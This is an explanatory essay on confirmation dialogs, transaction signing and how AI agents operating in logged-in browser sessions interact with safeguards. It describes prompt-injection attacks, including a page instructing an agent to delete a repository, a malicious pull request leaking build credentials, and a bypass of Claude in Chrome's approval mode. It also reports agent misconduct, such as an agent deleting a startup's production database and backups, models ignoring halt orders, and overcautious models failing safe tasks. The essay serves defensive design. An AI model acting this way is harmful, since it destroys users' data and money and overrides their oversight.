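A passkey prompt can show that somebody was at the device without showing what they wanted. Many sites address this with a separate confirmation dialog, which asks the user to confirm one particular action. These dialogs mostly catch mistakes by people who are authorized to take the action. An agent can usually answer one by itself, and its answer is weak evidence of what the user wants.

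### Identity and intent

A site can ask "Is this the account holder?", "Do you mean to do this?", both questions or neither.

| | Doesn't ask whether the user means it | Asks whether the user means it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't check who it is** | An ordinary click | Typing a repository's name before deleting it |
| **Checks who it is** | A password prompt | A signed bank transfer |

A stranger at an unattended computer can type the repository's name into a confirmation dialog as easily as its owner can. A password prompt keeps the stranger out, but the owner enters the same password for every action, so it doesn't show which action they intend. A bank that shows the amount and recipient, then requires a signature covering both, gets evidence of who is approving the payment and what they intend to approve.

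Problems arise when a site treats proof of a user's identity as proof of their intent, or the reverse, as when a site accepted a fingerprint as approval of an attacker's access key.

### What each design catches

Sites build intent checks in several ways, each suited to a different mistake.

| Design | What the user has to do | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no box | Press a second button | A slip, such as hitting "Delete" instead of "Edit" |
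| Typed name | Type the name of the thing to delete | The right action on the wrong object |
| Delay | Wait before the button works or the action takes effect | A reflex click or a hasty decision |
| Two-step deletion | Nothing at first, but the user can restore the item for a while | A mistake that becomes obvious only later |

GitHub's *Deleting a repository* describes a combination of confirmation steps for deleting a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. The user presses "Delete this repository" in the settings, then a button to say they want to delete it, then another to say they have read and understood the effects. They then type the repository's name and press "Delete this repository" again. An older version of the instructions had only the typed name and one final button after the first press.

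GitHub says that typing the name verifies that the user is deleting the correct repository. This helps a developer who has a dozen similarly named projects and has opened the wrong one, but it doesn't test whether she understands the consequences. Deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, the copies that other people have made, and she could type the name without knowing that. GitHub also has a button to confirm having read the effects, but someone can press it without reading them.

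GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days. That helps with a mistake no dialog caught, as long as somebody notices in time.

Cloud providers often offer a stricter version called deletion protection. While this setting is on, the provider refuses every request to delete the database, including requests from programs. To delete it, someone has to turn the setting off and then send a second request. This prevents a database from being deleted as a side effect of a broader operation, such as a clean-up script that removes everything whose name starts with "test".

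The refusal happens on the provider's server, so it also covers routes that never show a dialog. In April 2026, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. According to the founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company's API let a single call delete the storage and the backups kept on it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also reports his complaint that he saw no step that required typing "DELETE".

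Requiring a typed word might have made little difference, since a program can send "DELETE" along with the command. Deletion protection would have required a separate request to turn it off, but the agent's token reportedly gave it authority over the company's whole cloud account, so it could probably have sent that request too. Deletion protection reliably stops an agent only if the agent's credential can't turn it off.

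### Whether people read dialogs

All these designs except deletion protection and the recovery period depend on the user paying attention. Several experiments suggest that people soon stop.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button text indicating that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers suggest that people have learned from software licence agreements to accept such dialogs blindly.

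The result also shows that some users read the buttons, or the wording would have had no effect. But those users might well have accepted a more ordinary dialog without noticing that they could refuse. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a user considered the question.

Brain imaging shows that attention to security warnings drops quickly with repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track people's brain activity as they looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It fell less for warnings whose appearance changed each time.

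That study covered single sessions. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed people for five days and found the same pattern. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, report a five-day experiment with 15 people that also tracked their eyes. In the three seconds a warning was visible, participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. The research teams overlap and the experiments are very similar, so the later work isn't fully independent confirmation.

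People may look less at a warning and still heed it, so the 2018 paper adds a field experiment on behaviour. The researchers built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on them. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day.

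At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. This small effect added up because the students saw about 71 warnings each.

As the study went on, a student's acceptance became weaker evidence that an app was safe. If we assume the students accepted every safe app, they were at first 7.7 times as likely to accept a safe app as a risky one, because they accepted 13% of the risky ones (1 / 0.13). By the end, they were 2.2 times as likely with the unchanging design and 4.2 times as likely with the changing one.

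The students knew the rule, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. But they earned course credit for installing apps and may have cared less about the task as the weeks passed. Responding to a warning about an app's permissions is also a different decision from deleting something.

Requiring users to type the repository's name may work better, because most people rarely delete repositories and the required text is different each time, a little like a warning that changes its appearance. Still, some users find this tedious. *GitHub Repo Delete Name Copy* (NullDev, 2023) is a small browser script that fills in the name automatically, so for anyone who installs it, a completed field shows only that software read the page.

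### An agent that types the name

An agent can do what NullDev's script does. In that case, the typed name tests whether the agent's actions are consistent with each other, but only sometimes whether they match what the user asked for.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete "shop-site-old", and GitHub shows the typed-name field for whichever repository the agent has opened. There are several ways this could go wrong:

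- The agent opens "shop-site" by mistake and copies the name from the page. The names match, and GitHub deletes the wrong repository.
- The agent opens "shop-site" by mistake but types the name from the developer's request. The names don't match, so GitHub refuses and the agent has a chance to notice.
- The agent reads an outdated note that lists "shop-site" as obsolete and decides to delete that too. It types the name it meant to type.
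- An attacker's text on a page tells the agent to delete "shop-site". Again, the agent types the name it meant to type.

The dialog catches the mistake only when the agent types the name from the request. It helps people because they make that mistake too. In the other cases, GitHub receives the correct name even though the developer hasn't agreed to the deletion.

An agent can check the details of a request and still wrongly approve it. In one of Hossen's attack runs, GPT-5.5 reported that it had verified the program and the workspace before it approved access, but the instruction to check them came from the attacker's note, not from the user.

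Agents may also treat a dialog box as an obstacle to clear. In an example from *RiOSWorld* (2025), a safety benchmark, an agent that was changing a username closed an unrelated pop-up by clicking "OK". That agent sometimes missed the X button because of limited skill, and newer agents probably miss it less often.

### Whether a warning makes an agent stop

The dialog may still help, because it puts the consequence into the text the agent reads. Unlike a tired person, the agent may read every word each time. An agent about to delete a repository might read what will happen to the forks, realize that the user didn't expect this, and stop.

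A confirmation dialog also appears before the action, when the agent can still stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents recognized the reason to stop only after acting, for example cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A dialog that stated the problem before the cancellation would at least have appeared in time to prevent it.

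Whether agents act on such text is less certain. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which harmless-looking facts on different screens together indicated a danger. In one, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. According to her record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session's page lists the tub at 40 °C.

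General-purpose models including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi confirmed the dangerous action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22%. The same sentence stopped agents far less often when it was in the email on the screen. Agents often confirmed the action even after writing down the conflict, as one DeepSeek model did in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

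Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol were much more cautious and took the dangerous action in at most 3.6% of runs. But three of the five configurations of these models finished only 24% to 66% of the safe versions, so part of their caution was a failure to act at all.

A dialog is text on the screen, so these results suggest that agents give a warning there less weight than the same warning from the user. Developers want agents to distrust instructions on web pages because of prompt injection, and an agent that has learned to do so may also discount legitimate warnings. However, the warning in this test was part of an email. An agent has to respond to a dialog before it can continue, so it may give the dialog's text more weight.

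An experiment with server notices supports the same conclusion, though with older models. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents log in to a server that displayed a notice prohibiting automated access. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of the agents that received the notice withdrew. When ordered to halt mid-task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs. In 20 of those runs, the order came as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. A confirmation dialog also tends to appear when the agent has almost finished its task.

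None of these experiments used a confirmation dialog as the warning. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) tested added confirmation steps with agents and found that they made tasks take more work, but didn't measure whether they made anything safer. A brief search found no experiment that showed agents a typed-name dialog and counted how many stopped.

A user's impatience with confirmation dialogs can have a lasting effect on an agent, even though agents don't grow bored with dialogs as people do. In a scenario from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before permanently deleting a file of notes, and the user tells it to just handle it. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action without confirmation prompts. A remark about one unimportant file could then affect how the agent treats a later deletion that matters.

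An agent could also pass a dialog's question to the user, which would restore the dialog's original purpose, but sites can't count on that. In 100 of Munirathinam's runs, the server displayed a mild warning that allowed the agent to continue, and no agent mentioned it to the user. A site that wants the user to see the consequence of an action therefore has to show it to the user directly rather than through the agent.

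## Transaction signing and the details it fixes

An agent can answer a confirmation dialog that describes an action, while a passkey prompt may need a person but usually doesn't describe the action. Banks have combined the two approaches in transaction signing, the most common form of transaction binding. The customer approves the payee and amount on a device or app outside the browser, which then produces a code that works only for that payment.

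### Malware in a logged-in bank session

British losses from online banking fraud reached £21.4 million in the first half of 2008, up 185% on a year earlier, according to Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) in *Optimised to Fail*. Some banks had already introduced one-time codes, which customers read from a printed list or a small electronic device. These codes stopped a criminal who stole a password and tried it the next day, but not malware that acted while the customer was logged in. Such an attack could work as follows:

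1. A customer logs in and enters a £250 transfer to her plumber.
2. Malware in her browser sends the bank a transfer to a criminal's account instead, while her screen still shows the plumber's details.
3. The bank asks for a one-time code.
4. The customer expects this, because she is making a payment, and types in the code.
5. The code is genuine and unused, so the bank pays the criminal.

A second code wouldn't have helped. It would only have confirmed again that the customer had the list or device, and she would have typed it in just as willingly.

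Browser malware is probably the closest earlier case to a misled agent in a session. In both cases, the bank receives a request from the customer's own browser, with the right cookie, for a payment she doesn't want. But malware is designed to hide what it does, while an agent that has misread an invoice may report the payment accurately afterwards. The malware's victim also knows whom she meant to pay, whereas someone who asks an agent to find and pay an invoice may never have seen the right account number, so she has less to compare with whatever the bank shows her.

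### A code that fits one payment

The remedy is to compute the code from the payment details. Drimer and colleagues describe a robust device for doing this, with a trustworthy display, a secure way for the customer to approve what it shows, and tamper-resistant key storage. Such devices typically cost $100 or more, so banks looked for cheaper ones.

In simplified form, the device computes

*code* = shorten(MAC(*K*, *payee*, *amount*, *counter*)).

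A MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose result changes unpredictably if any input changes. Nobody can compute it without the secret key *K*, which only the bank and the device (or the bank card inside it) hold. The counter goes up each time, so an old code doesn't work again. Shortening the result gives a number a person can type.

Suppose the customer approves £250 to account 20481736, and malware changes one digit of the account number before the payment reaches the bank. The codes in this table are invented.

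| | Account | Amount | Counter | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on the device | 20481736 | £250 | 41 | 730518 |
| Received by the bank | 20481796 | £250 | 41 | 194062 |

The bank computes 194062 from the details it received, but the customer typed 730518, so the bank refuses the payment. The malware can't supply the right code because it doesn't have *K*. Two six-digit codes would match by accident about once in a million times.

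This code isn't strictly a digital signature, because the bank has the key too and could have computed the code. A passkey's signature doesn't have this weakness, since the bank never receives the private key.

The malware could instead change the account number before the customer approves it. The device would then show the criminal's account number, and she would have to notice the change. The protection therefore depends on a property known as "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the code covers exactly the details the person sees. It fails if software can alter the display or if the code leaves out an important detail.

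### Card readers, cameras, text messages and apps

British banks gave customers a handheld reader for their debit cards. The customer inserts the card, enters its PIN, types the payment details and copies the resulting code into the bank's website. The reader isn't connected to the computer, so malware can't change what it displays. But it requires a lot of typing, and Drimer and colleagues report that the readers were unpopular when banks introduced them.

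With an optical reader, the customer does not have to type the transaction details. In a system from the company Cronto, the bank's website shows a special barcode, and the customer scans it with a camera phone or a dedicated device, which then displays the full details. A barcode can carry more data than a customer would want to type, so the bank does not need to shorten the account number. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, so he had an interest in recommending it, but this advantage follows from the design.

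A bank can also compute the code itself and send it in a text message with the amount and payee. European rules appear to allow this, since the EBA has confirmed that the code needn't be computed on the payer's device. But someone else may receive the message. Criminals who had the online banking login of a South African institute's finance chief showed a phone shop a counterfeit ID and got a replacement SIM card for her number. They then received the bank's codes and took about £6,000.

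*Secure Payment Confirmation* (Verbücheln, 2025) lists banking apps among the existing ways to confirm transactions. These apps can show the payment on the phone and ask for a fingerprint or PIN, so the customer doesn't have to copy a code.

For an agent, these methods differ mainly in what it can reach.

| Method | Where the user sees the details | What an agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Card reader with typed digits | On the reader, as she types | Nothing, if the reader is separate from the computer |
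| Optical reader | On the reader's screen | Nothing, if the reader is a separate device |
| Text message | On her phone | The code, if her messages also appear on a computer the agent controls |
| Banking app | On her phone | The approval, if the agent can operate the phone and knows the PIN |

An agent that copies a code from a text message bypasses this safeguard, because the user may never read the payee and amount sent with it.

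Customers can also undo the separation. The British readers contain no secrets, so a program on a computer with an ordinary smart card slot can do the same job. Drimer and colleagues expected demand for such programs because they save typing and can connect to accounting software. They warned that malware would then have access to both the card and the PIN. A desktop agent would have similar access if the card stayed in the slot and the agent knew the PIN.

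### What the British codes left out

Drimer and colleagues recorded the messages between cards and readers, and imitated both, to work out how the British system operated. They found that two banks, using almost the same hardware, protected different parts of a payment.

| | NatWest | Barclays |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Last four digits of the account number | Account number |
| Amount | Not covered | Covered |
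| Random number from the bank | Four digits | None |

At NatWest, malware could have changed £250 to £2,500 without affecting the code. It could also have changed the payee if the criminal had an account ending in the same four digits, as about one in 10,000 would.

NatWest also asked for a code when a customer changed personal details. There was no account number to enter, so the customer typed 4444 instead. The code therefore didn't depend on the new details, and an agent that entered the wrong phone number would have had a valid approval for it.

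Barclays covered more of the payment but included nothing to show that the code was recent. A criminal with a tampered shop terminal could have collected codes from a customer's card and used them later, as long as the customer hadn't logged in to the bank in between.

NatWest's random number was meant to prevent this, but it was too short. Suppose a tampered terminal collects the card's responses to 100 random four-digit numbers, and the criminal later gets 100 challenges from the bank. That makes 10,000 pairs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of matching. The chance of at least one match is

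1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The reader's display was also unhelpful. When a Barclays customer had to enter the payee's account number, the display showed only "REF:". NatWest customers had to check that the last four digits of a number on the website matched the account they wanted to pay. Drimer and colleagues thought the instructions were so unclear that a fake site could probably persuade people to enter the wrong number, but they didn't test this on customers.

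They blamed these faults on trying too hard to save typing and money. A German version of the reader avoided several of them by displaying a specific prompt such as "account number", including the type of request in the calculation, and leaving room for a random number of up to seven digits.

Barclays raised its transfer limit from £1,000 to £10,000 after introducing the readers. Fraud may have become harder, as the bank believed, but each successful fraud could now cost ten times as much.

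### Dynamic linking in European law

European law now requires payment codes to cover the amount. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. When a payment company applies strong customer authentication to a remote payment, it must meet four requirements:

1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to both.
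3. The company accepts only a code that corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid.

The company must also protect the information it shows the payer from tampering at every stage, which is close to a legal version of "what you see is what you sign". Under Article 4, each code can be used only once.

NatWest's 2009 design would fail these requirements because it didn't cover the amount. Even a device that covers both the amount and the payee can have trouble with the payee's account number. According to a question submitted to the EBA, some hardware devices accept only digits. An IBAN, the international form of an account number, also contains letters, so these devices can't compute a code over it exactly as written.

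Dynamic linking applies only when the bank asks for strong authentication, so the exempt payments described earlier may have no code. Users can also create an exemption by adding a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries. Changing the list requires strong authentication, but the bank may then skip it for payments to anyone on the list, and the regulation sets no maximum amount. If a user approves the wrong addition, an agent may be able to pay that payee repeatedly without asking the user again.

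A new Payment Services Regulation is meant to replace much of the current payment law. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April still requires authentication for remote payment orders to be linked to "a specific amount and a specific payee". The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for December 14, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably starting between November 2028 and January 2029.

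### Batches, shopping carts and shared phones

Companies often approve many transfers at once, for example to pay salaries. For such a batch, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees, but doesn't mention the amount for each payee. A batch could therefore satisfy the rule even if an agent divided the total incorrectly among the payees.

Suppose a manager approves the first column below, and a confused agent submits the second.

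| Payee | Approved | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | €2,000 | €500 |
| Ben | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| Carla | €500 | €2,000 |
| Total | €4,000 | €4,000 |

The total and the payees are the same, so a code that covered only what the regulation requires would still be valid. A careful bank would include every line when calculating the code.

A bigger danger is that the manager sees too little to decide. If her phone shows only "3 payments, €4,000", the agent could replace Carla with a stranger before asking for approval. The code would then be specific to the stranger, and the bank would correctly accept it. Article 5 doesn't settle how much of a batch she must see, and the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee.

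Purchases have a similar gap because the payee and the amount don't describe the goods. If the €80 gift card and the €80 printer cartridge in the earlier example came from the same shop, an approval screen showing only the payee and the amount would look the same for both.

The display is less trustworthy when the bank session and the approval app are on the same phone. Malware that controlled the phone could start a payment in the bank session and try to approve it in the app. The European Commission requires payment companies to reduce this risk by running the software in separate secure environments, checking for alterations to the software or device, and limiting the consequences of any alteration.

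These measures are designed for a compromised phone. An agent that the user allows to operate her phone may not have altered anything, so a check for tampering might not detect it. If the app accepts a PIN that the agent knows, the agent could approve its own payment. A fingerprint check would still require the user, who could read the details before touching the sensor.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

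Secure Payment Confirmation brings transaction signing to the browser. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is still a draft standard. It extends WebAuthn, the passkey system described earlier, so that the signature covers the payment as well as the login challenge. A purchase works as follows:

1. The shop contacts the bank that issued the card. The bank sends a random challenge and a list of the user's passkeys.
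2. The shop's page gives these to the browser, along with the payee, the total and a description of the card.
3. The browser shows these details in its own dialog, and the user agrees to pay.
4. The user passes a passkey check that requires user verification, typically with a fingerprint or PIN.
5. The passkey signs a record that includes the payment details, and the shop sends the result to the bank.
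6. The bank checks that the payee, total, card and challenge are the ones it expected before it authorizes the payment.

The signed record has the type "payment.get" instead of the usual "webauthn.get", so a bank can reject a login signature that someone tries to use for a payment, or a payment signature that someone tries to use for a login. Verbücheln lists this kind of confusion among the problems with using ordinary WebAuthn for payments.

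A bank could try to make a signature cover a payment by putting the payment details in an ordinary passkey challenge. The W3C objects that the challenge is meant to stop someone from reusing an old signature, that each bank would have to invent its own format, and that the browser wouldn't show users the details they were signing.

Secure Payment Confirmation prevents a malicious web page from skipping the browser's dialog or changing the signed record. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, describes Secure Payment Confirmation as a way for payment companies to meet the dynamic-linking rule.

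The details still appear on the same computer as the shop's page, and the user has to trust the browser to display them correctly. As with passkey prompts, the main risk is an agent that controls the desktop. It might click through the dialog in step 3, leaving the user with only the fingerprint prompt in step 4. If that prompt didn't repeat the amount, she could sign a payment without having read how much it was for. A separate phone or reader would protect better against this agent.

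The specification also includes a testing mode, "autoAccept", in which the browser behaves as if the user had seen and accepted the details. Browsers are supposed to allow it only when a developer's automation tool is controlling them. Some agents also use automation tools, so their makers need to keep this mode off for real payments. The passkey check is a separate step, so the mode wouldn't by itself supply a fingerprint.

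Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge since August 2025 but none in Firefox or Safari, so shops still need another method for many of their customers.

### Mandates signed in advance

All these methods need a person present at the time of payment, which is inconvenient if an agent is supposed to shop overnight. A signed mandate lets the user give approval in advance, and a shop or bank can then check the agent's purchase against the mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses such mandates.

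The more details a mandate fixes, the less freedom the agent has. If the user signs for one cartridge of a particular model, from a named shop, for €80, the agent has almost no freedom. If she signs for "printer supplies, up to €100", the agent chooses the product and the shop, and a hidden instruction on a web page could influence both choices. The €100 limit would stop an order for €640 but not one for an €80 cartridge that doesn't fit her printer.

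Somebody also has to be able to check the conditions. A bank can compare a price with €100, but it can't easily tell whether an agent followed an instruction to find good value. A shop could check the product model, although a dishonest shop would have no reason to.

The user also has to sign the mandate somewhere the agent can't reach. If the agent writes the mandate and its software holds the signing key, the signature proves only what the agent said the user wanted.

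Payment law already allows some approvals in advance, with the same trade-off. Under the current European rules, a user can authenticate once for a series of payments with the same amount and payee, and the bank may make the later payments without asking again. The Council of the EU's text for the new regulation would let the amount vary for some recurring transfers, if the user has agreed beforehand to the circumstances. Utility bills need this flexibility, but it leaves the user more to check afterwards.

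### Approving the wrong payment

Suppose a user asks an agent in her browser to pay a plumber's €1,200 invoice. An attacker posing as the plumber has emailed her a new account number. The agent relies on the email and enters the attacker's account number under the plumber's name. Her banking app shows the plumber's name, the account number and €1,200, and she approves the payment.

The payment didn't change after she approved it, so the code is valid and the signing system worked correctly. But the agent was misled before it proposed the payment, and she didn't know the plumber's real account number. She would have been much more likely to notice if the attacker had also raised the amount to €12,000.

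A bank can check whether the payee's name matches the account number. The Paypers reports that payment providers in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 9, 2025. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains that the new regulation would extend it to other credit transfers. The check should find that the account doesn't belong to the plumber. The warning needs to appear in the user's banking app, because if it appears only on the web page, the agent may dismiss it before she sees it.

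Signing is therefore much better at preventing changes after approval than at stopping bad proposals. If an agent proposes *w* wrong payments and users notice and refuse a share *n* of them, about *w* × (1 − *n*) go through. With ten wrong proposals, about five go through if *n* is 0.5 and about one if *n* is 0.9.

The app-store experiment described earlier suggests that *n* could fall over time. But the students in it were judging app permissions, and people may be more careful with their own payments. They may be less careful, though, when the amount is right and only an unfamiliar account number is wrong.

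The agent needs the user's approval for each payment that isn't exempt, so even an inattentive user limits it to some extent, as she would if every action required a passkey.

Her approval can also count against her in a dispute. Drimer and colleagues complained that a British bank could win a case before the ombudsman just by claiming that someone had used the card's chip and PIN. Under the Council's text, payers generally don't bear losses from unauthorized payments if the bank skipped strong authentication. A user who approved the attacker's account on her phone would find it harder to argue that the payment was unauthorized, even though the agent had chosen the account.

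### Why few other sites sign actions

Transaction signing suits payments unusually well. The amount and payee are short and describe most of what matters, the user can often recognize both, and a mistake obviously costs money. A change to a document's sharing settings, or the effects of deleting a folder, would be harder to fit on a phone screen in a form that people would read.

Most other sites also lack the banks' legal and financial reasons to pay for such a system. They would have to build much of it themselves, because Secure Payment Confirmation has fields only for payments and the current version of WebAuthn has no standard field for other actions.

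Some actions, however, would be easy to sign. An email change has only one important detail, so a site with its own phone app could show the new address there and accept an approval only for that address. An agent could still propose the wrong address, but it couldn't use an approval meant for something else. A code host could do much the same for a new access key by showing who asked for it and what it would give access to, though many users would find that harder to judge.

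The Council's text requires banks to use strong authentication when a customer changes a password or contact details online, but it requires them to link that authentication to specific details only for payment orders. A bank could therefore ask a customer to approve "a change to your contact details" without showing the new phone number, much as NatWest's customers once typed 4444.

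## What an agent can do between checkpoints

Transaction signing protects a payment once a site requires approval, but most of an agent's actions in an ordinary session require no further approval. Some of these actions are serious on their own, and several minor ones can together produce the result that a checkpoint was meant to prevent. Agent makers have responded by adding their own checkpoints, and several proposals would add more privilege tiers to a session.

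### A morning in three accounts

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source project. Her browser is logged in to her webmail, a shop that has stored her card, and GitHub, where she hasn't entered sudo mode. At 9:00, she asks an agent in the browser to answer the overnight mail, reorder printer paper, and handle any simple pull requests (changes that other people propose to her project's code).

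In the mailbox, the agent sends nine replies in her name, forwards an invoice to her accountant and deletes some newsletters. At the shop, it orders the paper with her money. On GitHub, it merges two pull requests, which adds the proposed changes to the project, answers a question in public and publishes a new release for users to download. The agent has done all this by 9:20. Unless her bank challenged the payment, no website has required anything beyond the cookie.

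The mail and GitHub actions in the table don't appear on the lists of gated actions that Google and GitHub publish, although neither list is complete.

| Account | Action | What she can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Webmail | Sending or forwarding a message | Nothing, once the recipient has it |
| Webmail | Deleting messages | The deletion, until something empties the trash |
| Shop | Buying with the stored card | The order, usually until it ships |
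| Shop | Emailing a gift card | Usually nothing |
| GitHub | Posting private text in a public comment | The comment, but not any copies |
| GitHub | Merging a pull request | The change, but not what the code did in the meantime |
| GitHub | Publishing a release | The release, but not the downloads |

A project can require a second person to review each change before anyone merges it. An agent in one person's session then can't merge a change on its own, but the rule doesn't help a project with only one maintainer.

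### How ungated actions add up

GitHub asks users to reauthenticate before they add an SSH key or create an access token, because a stranger could use either one to change the code. But a stranger who can get the user's agent to make the change doesn't need a key or token.

Suppose one of the overnight pull requests comes from an attacker and alters the script that builds the project. The attacker writes in the description that the maintainer has already reviewed it, so the agent merges it with the others. If the project builds automatically after each merge, GitHub then runs the attacker's script. Builds often have access to passwords and tokens that the project stores for them, and the script can send these to the attacker. The attacker can therefore get working credentials without anyone creating new ones or passing a checkpoint.

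Other combinations involve more than one site, such as when an agent resets a shop password through the user's mailbox. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, gives the example of a user who asks for help finding a restaurant. A malicious comment leads the agent to take a reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website.

The shop receives an ordinary reset request, and the mail provider receives requests to open one message and perhaps send another. Neither can see the whole sequence. The agent's maker has a better chance of stopping the sequence because its software handles every step.

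### Chrome's checks on its agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits the Gemini agent in its browser. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and separates those the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. The agent can't add an origin without the function's approval, and the function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so text on a page can't directly influence it. The browser also hides unrelated embedded content, such as adverts, from the model.

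The first version was simpler and only tracked origins where the agent could both read and act.

If the developer asks only for printer paper, her mailbox probably isn't relevant, so an instruction hidden in a product review can't easily send the agent there. But her actual request covered mail, shopping and code, so all three sites would be within the limit. Giving the agent three separate tasks would protect her better.

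A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action before Chrome carries it out and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the raw web content, which makes it harder to manipulate but gives it less information to judge by. For example, "Merge this pull request" fits the developer's request whether the code is harmless or comes from an attacker. A separate classifier checks every page for prompt injection, but Parker acknowledges that it can't catch everything.

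Chrome also asks the user for confirmation at certain points:

- before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services
- before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read
- before purchases, messages and other consequential actions

Chrome can reliably apply the list of sensitive sites because it only has to compare addresses. Recognizing a consequential action takes judgment, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Berschadski (2026) makes a firmer claim in *Future Mode Part 2*, saying Chrome requires explicit approval before the agent finalizes a contract, submits a payment or sends a mass email. In the developer's case, Chrome should ask about the paper and perhaps about the nine replies, but it is less clear whether it would ask about the merge.

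### Logins and payments in other products

The table compares how several products handle passwords and payments.

| Product | Logins and passwords | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Asks before signing in with a saved password | Asks for approval or leaves the last step to the user |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | The user fills in a form the model can't see | Asks for confirmation in the chat |
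| Codex Chrome extension | Uses sessions already open in Chrome | Not established |
| Claude in Chrome | Uses open sessions, and asks before entering sensitive information | Prohibited |
| Comet | Uses open sessions, and declined to type into password fields in one test | Can buy, but when it asks is not established |

In the cloud browser, OpenAI has another model check each sign-in request for phishing before the user sees the form. By default, ChatGPT asks the user before it visits a new website. Users can let it approve sites itself or allow every site, but it is still supposed to ask before making a payment or booking.

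OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, can work in the user's own Chrome sessions. Codex asks before using each new website, and the user can allow a site permanently. The extension has Chrome's permission to read and change data on all websites, so OpenAI's software, not Chrome, keeps Codex away from sites the user hasn't approved.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can approve each action, have an automated check review actions, or skip approvals. The automated check is the default in the newer side panel. In every mode, Claude needs permission to authorize another program, and may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages. Anthropic's launch announcement, however, says Claude waits for the user before a purchase, so the two documents may describe different versions.

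Neither of the guide's lists includes sending an email, posting in public or merging code. By default, whether Claude asks the developer about these actions depends on the automated check.

Some products add checks for financial sites. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says Claude asks before opening them. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser pauses on them to make sure the user is watching.

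AI Central's *Open Sesame!* describes Perplexity's Comet as an assistant that can buy things, send emails and manage calendars through the user's accounts. Comet has asked for confirmation more often since the attack on 1Password.

### Who enforces the makers' checks

All these checks run in the browser, in an extension or on the agent maker's servers. The website only receives a request to send a message, and an ordinary request doesn't show whether the user approved it, an automated check passed it, or the user had turned approvals off.

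The record of what the agent did also stays with the user. Chrome logs the agent's steps and marks in the browsing history which pages the agent opened in the background. If the user later disputes a purchase, the shop doesn't have the log or the history.

A checkpoint in the agent's software is also only as secure as that software. AI Central reports that the security company LayerX used a crafted link to make Comet leak data from connected services. LayerX also showed that another browser extension could give Claude in Chrome instructions. Within three hours, LayerX bypassed Anthropic's first patch by switching Claude into the mode that doesn't require approval. That switch would not affect a bank's approval app, because the bank decides whether approval is needed.

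### How often prompt injection succeeds

The best recent result for a browser agent comes from Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic lists browser use among the areas where the model's resistance to prompt injection improved most.

Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers can also study a particular product for longer than a test allows.

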